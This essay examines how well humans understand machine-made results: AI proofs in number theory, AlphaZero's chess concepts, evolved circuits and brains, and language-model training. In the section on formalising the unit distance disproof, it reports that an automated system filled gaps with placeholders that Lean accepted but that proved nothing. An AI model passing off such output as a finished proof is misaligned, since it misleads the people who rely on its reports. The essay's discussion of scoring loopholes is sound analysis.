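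The second step rules out zeros to the right of the line. Such a zero would add a wave to G(y) whose height grew faster than the square root of y. Because a wave goes up as well as down, a strong enough upper limit on sums of this kind would exclude it. The third step uses a known symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so none can lie on the left either.

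Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the upper limit. The proof uses a chain of "theta lifts", each of which turns a highly symmetric function into another in a different setting. To deal with primes up to x, the chain needs about √x links. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how this leads to a limit by estimating the size of one quantity from above and from below. The upper estimate falls as the error in the prime sum rises, so too large an error would put the upper estimate below the lower one, which is impossible.

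Filling in that outline has been much harder. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 hypotheses without proving any of them outright. On 2 December Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but left one arithmetic bound underived. Both texts explain how the hypothesis follows from an estimate about primes, but neither fully proves the estimate.

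Liu's paper, which came out in late November, goes further by trying to prove every step from the existing mathematical literature without relying on the Lean code. It runs to about 700 pages. A specialist reading ten pages a day would need about ten weeks to finish it, so nobody has had time to absorb it properly. Liu also used AI models for drafting, reasoning and auditing, so the paper's existence doesn't show how much of it any person could explain without help.

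A good test of whether people understand an idea is whether they can use it to do something new. On 29 November Liu and AxiomMath, a company that builds AI for mathematics, independently released proofs of the hypothesis for a wider class of functions, using the same basic strategy. Because AI systems can also extend an argument, these proofs show only that people and machines together can do so. They would be strong evidence of human understanding if people had produced them alone.

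The proof so far looks like a case of delay. Human mathematicians invented its main tools, such as theta lifts and Galois representations, but it needs an unusual number of them. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which is more than most number theorists know. A group of people can divide up that material. In terms of the four conditions set out earlier, the proof at first had no accurate explanation that anyone could follow, but nobody has found a concept in it that humans cannot form.

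### A disproof that people explained on the day it came out

People had a much easier time with a result from May 2026. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. On a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, each point far enough from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes 1 gives nearly 8n pairs at unit distance when the number of points, n, is large. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, so bigger grids do a little better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More exactly, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

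An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. OpenAI announced it on 20 May, and on the same day nine mathematicians published a shorter, simpler version of the proof with their comments. They had received the proof before the announcement, so we can't tell from the date how long they took to understand it. OpenAI's staff had already worked on the model's explanation.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) describe the new construction as a generalisation of Erdős's. The points of his grid correspond to the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with a sequence of more complicated number systems, which contain far more numbers of size exactly 1. Each system forms a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, and projecting part of that lattice onto the plane gives the points of the construction.

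Nobody could have found this by drawing it. In the version the nine mathematicians worked out, ε is about 6.24 × 10^−38, so n would need nearly 5 × 10^36 digits for n^ε to reach even 2. Specialists can still follow the proof, which takes a few pages, because they don't have to picture the points.

The mathematicians also improved on the model's argument, which used many prime numbers to produce the numbers of size 1. After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough. Alon and colleagues call the model's version "unnecessarily subtle". They could hardly have simplified it this way without understanding it. In the same month, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved another well-known conjecture in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, which cites the work on unit distances.

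Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, suggests that people missed the construction because finding it required an unlikely combination of things, each possible for a human. A good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős always believed, think other number systems worth trying, and know enough of a distant branch of number theory to make them work. Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and wide technical knowledge, which are advantages of speed and memory more than of quality.

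Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, measures how far a proof is from what people could have found by its "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". This considers the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, rather than the shortest program that outputs it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is about 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the first hint, "look for a counterexample", takes only one bit, though it would have surprised most experts. Once they had it, generalising Erdős's grid would be natural to try. Sawin suggested that a later hint would be to use number systems of increasing degree but keep the primes bounded.

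Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about distances between points. If so, the machine's proof was closer to what experts already knew than some human proofs were. He calls this speculation and doesn't expect it to hold for long, since he thinks AI will soon solve problems that people can't dismiss as easier than expected. His measure also depends on what experts already know, so a proof that needs a thousand bits of hints today might need ten once its ideas are in textbooks.

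Number theorists have also worked through an OpenAI proof that there are no "Siegel zeros", hypothetical zeros that would lie unusually close to 1. Several people rewrote the argument in turn until it was easier to follow and they could use it to prove other things. Granville's *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (2026) gives a "more precise and arguably easier version" that builds on earlier ones by Ben Green, Paul Pollack and others. Granville used Claude for technical details but writes that the ideas came from the literature, two colleagues and himself.

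People understood the unit distance disproof before they had a complete formal version, the opposite order from the Riemann case. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to write the disproof in Lean. An automated system lacked some of the number theory it needed and filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team completed its version only by assuming the two deepest results that the proof relies on. Lean worked correctly in both cases, but people had to notice that the result was not a full proof.

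### Whether a checked proof is enough

Mathematicians have argued since 1976 about proofs that nobody can read. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to a finite list of cases, too long for people to check by hand, and had a computer check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that accepting such a proof brought an empirical element into mathematics. Other mathematicians produced a simpler computer proof in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed one that a proof assistant checked in full.

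These later proofs gave people better reasons to trust the theorem, but they still needed a computer. After 50 years, that need is the best candidate among the mathematical examples for a lasting limit. The limit is on how much people can check, since each case uses only ideas that they understand. A short proof would remove it, but nobody knows whether one exists.

Human proofs can also be too long for one reader. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred people. According to Fukui, no referee ever read all of it. A gap remained until 2004, two decades after the proof was declared complete.

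Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who writes as an outsider to mathematics, thinks that peer review is no longer needed to decide whether a formal proof is correct. He thinks people's job is now to choose the right formal statement beforehand and to work out afterwards why it is true. He learned this after he wrongly believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee doubted the proof and told him to try Lean. When he did, he had to state one step as a separate claim, and saw that his manuscript didn't prove it.

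The mathematician Terence Tao sets a higher standard for proofs. In August, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain. He would regard such a proof as incomplete, and suggests that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede also hold that a proof must give humans understanding. By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct but unfinished when the Lean community certified it.

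The two sides disagree more about what a proof is for than about the facts. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and anyone who relies on one of them can now drop the "if", even without reading the proof. Someone who hopes to adapt the proof's methods to another problem gains nothing until a person or a machine explains them. A readable proof can also lack the certainty that a checked one provides. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

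A related dispute is about timing. The first mathematicians to study the AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations found the write-up "a thing to be deciphered rather than read", according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). The essay argues that mathematicians should withhold acceptance until there is an explanation. It also reports that the mathematician Scott Armstrong thinks people will understand the proof after a few weeks, so the only change is that the proof now comes before the understanding. For the Riemann hypothesis, Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years, by Torres's account. Liu's paper appeared about a week later, so Aaronson's forecast may prove too cautious about how soon a written proof would appear, though it could still be right about how long people will take to understand it.

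Tao recommends that mathematicians give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", his term for explaining results, reviewing them and eventually working them into textbooks. Otherwise proofs will pile up faster than people can absorb them. People might never get round to most of them, even if they could understand every one with enough effort.

Some of the difficulty comes from how AI systems write. Tao complains that they dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the new ones. Their writing can also be too smooth. Readers of a human proof can often recognize the hard part by an unusually careful passage or an apologetic remark, but a polished AI proof may contain no such signs. Human proofs can be hard to follow too. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes as a young man. He struggled through such papers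 until he understood how Bourgain thought, and eventually looked forward to reading them.

AI proofs may also use unfamiliar approaches. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results AI and human proofs cite for the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones, and the difference was more likely to appear in complex propositions. Euclid's geometry was long taught in schools, so a proof can differ from what a person would write and still be easy enough for a person to follow.

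Levent Doğan of Munich asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems but stay unable to explain them. Nothing in the cases so far suggests that it must. Claude helped with Sernau's readable edition and with Rubinstein's guide. If AI explanations keep improving, the delay between a proof and its explanation could shrink even as proofs get harder. People would then depend on a machine for the explanation as well as the proof, but they could still check a mathematical explanation step by step.

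### Move 37 and what AlphaZero taught grandmasters

Games provide a longer record of people learning from machines that outperform them. In March 2016, AlphaGo played a five-game match of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where traditional teaching advised against such a move. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play there at about one in 10,000. It won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

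Move 37 was unpredictable, but professionals could understand it afterward by studying the rest of the game to see what it had achieved. They have since taken up many ideas from Go programs. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which AlphaGo had also given a one-in-10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo responded badly and lost. If being very unexpected were enough to put a move beyond a player's comprehension, Lee's move would have been beyond AlphaGo's.

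Watching a machine play shows people its moves but not the ideas behind them. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such ideas and teach them to people. AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lines of play it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for patterns in the numbers that reliably distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.

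They then discarded most of the patterns, keeping only concepts that were new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. To test whether it was teachable, the researchers trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether this network chose better moves in other positions where the concept applied.

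Four top grandmasters took part in the final stage. Each first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions based on the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though some improved much more than others.

So very strong players could learn some of the ideas in AlphaZero's play that human chess had missed after a short period of study. Four people are too few to show how large the effect usually is, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to the task. The players also didn't master the ideas, since they still missed some of the best moves. The study doesn't show whether more teaching would have closed the gap or whether they would have stopped improving before then.

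The AlphaZero study was also not designed to find ideas that humans can't learn. The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, a weaker version of AlphaZero. This was a sensible way to choose lessons for a few busy grandmasters, but it would have excluded any concept too difficult for the weaker network before the grandmasters saw it.

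## Building minds by artificial evolution

From the early 1990s, Hugo de Garis worked on artificial brains that he planned to evolve through repeated random variation and selection, an approach he called evolutionary engineering. He accepted from the start that nobody would know how they worked, whereas the engineers behind AlphaZero did not set out to build something that people would struggle to understand.

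### How a genetic algorithm works

His main tool was the genetic algorithm, a computer procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. It represents each candidate design as a string of bits, which might stand for the wiring of a circuit or the connection strengths in a neural network. As de Garis and Korkin (2001) explain in *An artificial brain*, the program then tests, selects, copies and mutates the designs in a repeating cycle.

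Suppose that the aim is a string of six 1s, and that a string's score is the number of 1s it contains. No one would need a genetic algorithm for this, but it makes each step easy to check:

1. The program creates a population of four random strings: 010010, 110100, 001011 and 000100.
2. It scores them. They get 2, 3, 3 and 1.
3. It selects the two best, 110100 and 001011, and deletes the others.
4. It crosses these two by cutting both after the third digit and swapping the ends, which gives 110011 and 001100.
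5. It mutates each of the new strings by flipping one digit at random. If it flips the third digit of 110011, the result is 111011, which scores 5. If it flips the fourth digit of 001100, the result is 001000, which scores only 1.

The new population consists of the two parents and their two offspring. The average score has risen from 2.25 to 3, and the best from 3 to 5. The program will probably delete 001000 in the next round, and a mutation that flips the 0 in 111011 would produce the target, 111111. The program uses only the scores to decide which strings to keep, so it would run the same way if each string described a circuit and the score came from a voltmeter.

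### De Garis's argument

De Garis sets out the case for evolving brains in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996). It goes roughly like this:

1. A machine like a brain has too many parts for people to design.
2. A genetic algorithm needs only a score for each candidate. It doesn't matter how complicated the candidate is inside, or whether anyone understands it.
3. So, as long as the scores keep rising, evolution can produce working machines that are too complex for engineers to design or comprehend.

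De Garis calls the second point the "complexity independence" of evolutionary algorithms. He concedes the method may not be good science, because its products tend to be black boxes, but thinks it may be the only way to build systems with trillions of parts. De Garis (1991) had already argued that people could build an artificial nervous system even if its workings were probably too complicated to analyse.

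The opening premise is true if designing a brain means choosing every connection by hand. But having many parts does not in itself make something hard to design, since engineers can specify a billion identical memory cells by designing one and repeating it. The second premise is correct, as the six-digit example shows. The weak point is the condition that the scores keep rising. Nothing guarantees this, and the more complicated the task, the less likely a random change is to help.

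Human brains are the best evidence that evolution can produce complex minds. The investor Steve Jurvetson, in MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006), calls biological evolution the only "existence proof" that an evolutionary process can produce something more complex than what came before. But natural selection operated for billions of years across a whole planet, so its success doesn't show that a laboratory could repeat it with far less time and space.

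The argument also shows only that builders don't need to understand what they evolve, not that they couldn't understand it by studying it afterwards.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had proposed something similar three decades earlier. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), he imagined growing knowledge instead of deriving it. The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing* describes this "information farming" as making discoveries through a controlled process modelled on biological evolution. People would harvest theories that worked without having reasoned their way to them. Lem also expected machine intelligence to come from evolution because, as *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* quotes him, evolution "constructs philosophers", whereas design constructs only philosophies. He proposed no specific machine for this, but de Garis later tried to build one.

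### CAM-Brain and China-Brain

De Garis began by evolving small neural networks to control a simulated four-legged animal called Lizzy. One network made it walk straight, others made it turn, peck at food or mate, and still others detected prey and predators. Nearly every network he tried to evolve worked, but each one he added slowed the simulation. In 1993, at the ATR research laboratories near Kyoto, he started the CAM-Brain project to evolve networks in much faster special hardware.

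CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of several states, that update together at each clock tick. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. For example, a rule might turn an orange cell brown if the cells above, right, below and left of it are red, yellow, blue and green. De Garis's early two-dimensional version needed 11,000 such rules, all written by hand, to make the cells behave like a neural network. The team later switched to a simpler three-dimensional version with few enough rules to build directly into chips.

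In that version, each network grows inside a cube of 13,824 cells (24 × 24 × 24). A string of bits specifies where the neurons are and which way their branches grow. Some branches carry signals away from a neuron and others carry signals towards one, and a connection forms wherever the two kinds meet. Once the branches have filled the cube, the network starts signalling. Each neuron adds or subtracts 1 for every signal that arrives, and fires when its total passes a threshold, usually 2. The machine scores the network by comparing its output with the output the designers want. A genetic algorithm then changes the strings, typically using about a hundred of them over several hundred generations.

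Human "brain architects" were to do the rest by deciding what each network, or module, should do, how to score it and how to connect it to the others. They would therefore have understood the finished brain only in part. They would have known that module 3102 fed into module 63195 and what each was for, but not how either worked. Such a brain would have been much less mysterious than a mind that nobody can comprehend, and more like a company whose manager knows everyone's job but not how they do it.

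The original goal was a brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. De Garis had found that evolving a network of four neurons took 4.6 days on a workstation, but he estimated that a hundred of the machines available in 2001 could evolve a billion neurons in about two months. The estimate assumed the same ten strings and 100 generations for a billion neurons as for four, and the resulting 1,000 tests could hardly guide the wiring of so many neurons. De Garis warned that his figures were lower bounds and left out the time needed to evolve a brain in stages.

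In a 1997 talk, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he said that his group had made circuits containing 10 million neurons and would reach its target of a billion on time. The group planned to evolve a 10,000-module brain for a robot kitten in 1998. The CAM-Brain Machine, built by the American company Genobyte, was not ready for research until December 1999. It used 72 programmable chips and could hold 64,000 modules with about 75 million neurons in total, or 7.5% of the target.

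The modules were only moderately good. In one software simulation, the target was a series of about 110 binary digits, and the best evolved module got six wrong, each time by switching late. Another module followed a target curve fairly well, but only for a limited time. In *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines* (2001), de Garis, Buller and colleagues say that individual modules had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from them.

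The project never got that far. In an account Damien Broderick reposted in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (2002), de Garis explains that Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, bought one of the four machines for half a million dollars. Starlab didn't pay in full, so the hardware's designer switched the machine off over the internet, and the laboratory went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine running for only about a month. He reports that it did evolve modules in a few seconds, but there is no sign that it ever ran a complete brain.

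De Garis tried again in 2008 at Xiamen University with the China-Brain project, which had a target of 15,000 modules. *The China-Brain Project* (de Garis, Zhou and colleagues) later gave a target of 10,000 to 50,000 by the end of 2011. After six months, the team had evolved modules that recognised faces, shoes and mobile phones. The shoe detector correctly rejected faces about 95% of the time. The team had also decided to control its two-legged robot's movements with the manufacturer's software instead of evolving them. De Garis retired in late 2010, a year before the project was due to end, and nobody seems to have published an account of a finished brain.

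Money problems and faulty air-conditioning contributed a good deal to these failures, so they don't prove that the method couldn't work. But they leave us without evidence that joining thousands of evolved modules would produce anything like general intelligence.

### Thompson's tone detector

The clearest example of an evolved machine that its maker struggled to understand is a small circuit. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) tried to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a 10-by-10 corner of the cells on a programmable chip. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours.

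The task would have been easy with a clock to time the tones, but Thompson didn't allow one, or any parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time such slow tones directly, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each onto the real chip, played it five bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one did little more than copy its input. By generation 3,500 it looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared some 600 generations later. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks, including about two weeks for the 250,000 tests at five seconds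 each.

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether it still worked. It needed only 32 of the 100. Several of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he held them constant. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic effects.

He also explained why no engineer would have designed such a circuit. Engineers divide a system into parts that they can understand separately, then limit how the parts affect one another. For example, they use transistors as switches that are either on or off, and ignore what happens in between. Without these limits, a designer would need equations for every piece of metal and silicon and all their interactions. The genetic algorithm could work without them because it tested the real chip and never had to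 predict what the chip would do.

This suggests a general reason why evolved machines are often hard to understand. People can understand designed machines partly because designers keep them simple in particular ways, such as by building them from separate parts with limited interactions, even when this makes the machines perform worse. An evolved machine may not have such parts unless someone requires them.

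People could predict the output of Thompson's circuit without fully understanding how it worked. In its final form, it gave 0 volts for the low tone and 5 volts for the high one. But the gaps in their understanding made it harder to know when the circuit would fail. It worked over the 10°C range of temperatures it had been exposed to during the experiment, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

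In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, Thompson and Layzell (1999) used a range of techniques to investigate an evolved circuit and answered some useful questions about it, even though parts of it remained obscure. They also proposed surrounding such a circuit with simpler, well-understood parts that would detect when it failed and reset it.

Other evolved circuits have been harder to explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes oscillators that Layzell evolved with a colleague, Jon Bird. Many of them worked in ways the two researchers couldn't fully explain. Swapping the transistors for supposedly identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%. Some engineers were happy with any black box that did the job, while others wanted to know how it worked.

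### Hillis's sorting networks

An evolved design can be hard to explain even when it doesn't depend on the physics of a particular chip. The computer designer Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which put numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. To sort three numbers, for example, a network can compare the first two, then the last two, then the first two again. This turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2 and then into 1, 2, 3, and the last comparison changes nothing here.

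The goal is to sort a list with as few comparisons as possible. People had reduced the number needed for 16 numbers from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used a computer with 65,536 processors to evolve populations of 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations. He scored each network on how many test lists it sorted correctly. To help the search, he gave every network in the first generation the same 32 opening comparisons that most of the best human designs used.

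The best result had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design. The populations kept getting stuck on fairly good networks that no small change would improve. Most of the test lists had also become too easy to show which networks were better, so Hillis evolved the tests as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list that a network failed to sort. When one imperfect type of network became common, parasites that exposed its weakness multiplied, and the networks had to change again. This brought the number of comparisons down to 61, still one more than the best human design.

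In the 2016 Web of Stories interview *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis said he had evolved sorting programs much more efficient than any he could write. He could see every line of code but couldn't explain why it sorted numbers perfectly. He suspected there might be no explanation of the kind people want. He argued that people understand things by turning them into a story of causes and effects, and that not everything is simple enough for that. His example was a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of its few hundred neurons and their connections but can't explain how its nervous system works.

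Hillis's sorting network shows what kind of understanding is missing. Each of its 61 comparisons only puts two numbers in order, so anyone could follow a list through them in a few minutes. People can also be certain that the network always works, because a network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list. For 16 positions there are 2^16, or 65,536, such lists, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. But Hillis couldn't give a reason why the network works that was shorter than this check. Perhaps nobody had looked hard enough, or perhaps there is no such reason, as may also be true of the four colour theorem.

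Jurvetson thinks that reverse-engineering Hillis's program would have taught people little about evolved systems in general. He may be right, since each evolved design could work in a different way. But understanding the sorting problem itself does help. Other researchers later used the symmetry of sorting networks to break the problem into easier parts, then refined the results with an evolutionary algorithm. For some larger networks, they improved on designs from the previous half-century.

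### Scoring a general mind

Thompson and Hillis could both state exactly what they wanted. A test for general intelligence is much harder to write. It has to reward each small step towards that goal, because in a population of random neural networks, every candidate would completely fail a difficult exam, and the genetic algorithm would have no basis for choosing among them.

Scoring candidates was difficult even for a tone detector. Thompson's early experiments failed because they checked only whether the output counted as high or low, which gave no credit for small improvements. He then found that useless circuits that just connected the input to the output could get a positive score, and that populations stopped improving when they reached them. He had to adjust the formula so that these circuits scored zero. A test of general intelligence would have many more such loopholes, and people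 would find it harder to spot a candidate that was exploiting one if they couldn't understand how the candidate worked.

De Garis avoided the problem by scoring each module separately. But someone then has to know which modules a mind needs and how they fit together, which is much of the design work that evolution was supposed to make unnecessary. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour for a person to think up each module's function and score. At that rate, 64,000 modules would take 32,000 hours, or two years of work for 16 people. They expected a million-module brain to need about 250 people.

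The difficulty would remain even if an evolved machine took over its own development. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), de Garis imagined artilects experimenting on themselves and keeping the changes that worked. He believed humans couldn't understand what these changes meant, because this would take a greater intellect than ours. He also asked how an artilect could judge a change to the structures it used for judging. He thought the only available standard might be survival, as in biology. If so, the process would select for survival, which might not be the same as intelligence.

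Testing is another obstacle. Thompson needed 250,000 tests to set 1,800 bits, which was practical because each test took five seconds. Nobody could judge a general mind in five seconds. If each test took a day, 250,000 in a row would take nearly 700 years. Running many tests at once would shorten this, but each candidate would need its own computer powerful enough to run a mind.

### What became of the approach

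By 2001 the manufacturer had stopped making the programmable chips that both Thompson and de Garis used, and its newer ones suited evolution less well. A year later, de Garis predicted that quantum computers would largely replace evolutionary algorithms, because they could test every possible string at once. This was too optimistic, because a quantum computer gives only one result each time someone reads its output. Without other clues, it needs about 2^(N/2) steps to find one good string among 2^N, which is still about 2^900 steps for Thompson's 1,800 bits.

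Backpropagation turned out to be a much better way to train large neural networks. Each test in a genetic algorithm gives only one number. In the six-digit example, the test shows that 111011 scores 5 but not which digit is wrong. Backpropagation gives a separate correction for every weight, so a single example can guide billions of changes. But it works only if engineers can calculate the effect of a small change to the system. They couldn't do that for Thompson's chip, and genetic algorithms are still useful for problems of this kind.

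In 2016 Hillis still considered evolution "incredibly promising" for a different job, designing the structure of neural networks. People were choosing by hand how many layers a network should have and how to connect them. He wanted a computer to evolve these choices while ordinary training set the weights. More recently, engineers have used language models to generate the changes that a genetic algorithm would otherwise make at random.

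## Building minds by training large neural networks

Decades before anyone trained a large neural network, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments (Turing, 1950). He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, but hoped it would be quicker. He saw that training could correct a machine without waiting for a lucky mutation, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

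Turing wanted a machine that could be taught because writing its whole program by hand would take too long. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write a program of about a billion digits that could pass for a human in conversation. At the same rate, one person would need some 44 million years to write out a modern model with a trillion 16-bit weights.

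Turing also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary programming, by contrast, people tried to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

I. J. Good, who coined "ultraintelligent machine", suggested that programming alone might not be enough and that builders might need "random-looking" networks structured something like the brain (Good 1962). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) assumed that the machine would contain a vast artificial neural net. Good imagined giving each artificial neuron a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would connect by using nearly the same frequency, and reinforcement would strengthen the connection by improving the tuning. The instructor would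 need to know no more about meaning than a child's teacher does, because the network would largely handle meaning itself.

Good hoped to understand more of the result than Turing did. He thought designers would have to learn more about the brain or about thought first, and that a theory of how groups of neurons work together would make the machine's behaviour "partly explicable". Engineers never used the radio links and built today's networks without any such theory. But it is fair to describe these networks as huge systems that learn from experience, with hardly any built-in rules about meaning.

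### From predicting text to succeeding at tasks

Developers now train a large language model in two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text by giving a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the word that actually came next a probability p, its error, or "loss", is

loss = −log₂ p

A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and 90% gives about 0.15. Training lowers the loss over trillions of words.

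Getting a low loss on many kinds of text takes much more than grammar. A model that can add will predict what follows "38 + 47 =" better than one that can't, and a model that has learned some chemistry will do better on chemistry textbooks. Training for low loss can therefore teach both skills without anyone specifying them.

In the second stage, developers set tasks whose results a program can check, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or fixing faulty software so that it passes a test. If the model makes ten attempts at a problem and two succeed, the training program changes the weights to make the choices in those two attempts more likely and the choices in the other eight less likely. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often consist of such tasks, have begun to use at least as much computing power as text prediction. Developers usually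 freeze the weights before releasing the model.

Turing had already noticed that rewards would not be enough on their own, because a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can't receive more information than the number of them. A model that writes five thousand words and then learns only whether it passed receives at most one bit. When it predicts five thousand words of someone else's text, it gets a correction after every word. This makes the first stage, predicting text, a much more efficient way to teach a model a great deal, and it also means the model starts out with human language and ideas.

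### The step at which people lose track

Engineers understand the training procedure down to every multiplication, but they do not write the method the finished network uses.

A network could lower its loss on the earlier sum, 38 + 47, by memorising a table of sums, by adding the columns as children do at school, or by some method no one has thought of. The training rule rewards all of these equally if they give the right answer. The network ends up with whichever method reduces the error most easily from its current weights, and training can continue without anyone knowing which method that is.

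An engineer could record every correction that backpropagation makes to a weight and still not know what that weight contributes to the model's knowledge of chemistry. Each correction suits only the current examples, and the next ones may require the opposite change, so the weight's final value is a compromise among millions of corrections.

Park regards the gap between the simple rule and the complicated behaviour it produces as one of the central scientific facts of the moment. De Garis accepted a similar gap in his evolved brains, but researchers are in a better position with neural networks than Thompson was with his tone detector, because a network doesn't depend on stray electrical effects in one particular chip. Anyone with access can read every number inside it, run the same input twice, change a single value and see what happens to the output.

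### What more computing power buys

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the "effective compute" available for AI grows about tenfold a year. They get this by multiplying three trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms need only about a third as much computing power to reach the same result, which is worth another factor of 3:

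1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10. Another decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

Small changes to the inputs greatly change the total after ten years. The paper cites one estimate that puts the gain from algorithms at a factor of 6 a year instead of 3, which would make the total after a decade 2^10, or 1,024, times larger. If spending stopped growing, the other two trends would still give a factor of 4.5 a year, or about 3.4 million over the decade.

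However, a model's performance improves much more slowly than its effective compute grows. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%, and reducing it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase.

A modest improvement in each step can still greatly increase how often a model completes a long task. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Someone who recorded only finished tasks might think a new ability had appeared suddenly. Genewein and colleagues mention analyses suggesting that at least some apparent jumps come from this kind of scoring.

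The paper leaves open whether enough quantity eventually produces a difference in quality, and how long the inputs can keep growing. The supply of good human text may run out later this decade, and training models repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can make them worse, though careful selection of that output seems to help. Giving a model more time to think improves its answers, but with today's models the gains level off fairly quickly. The paper reports broad agreement that the current approach won't reach AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after release.

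A neural network's size alone doesn't determine how well people can understand it. A network with ten times as many weights gives researchers ten times as much to examine. But a small network may have to use the same units for several unrelated ideas, while a larger one might have room to represent them separately. The training data could affect how understandable a network is more than its size does.

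### Learning without human examples

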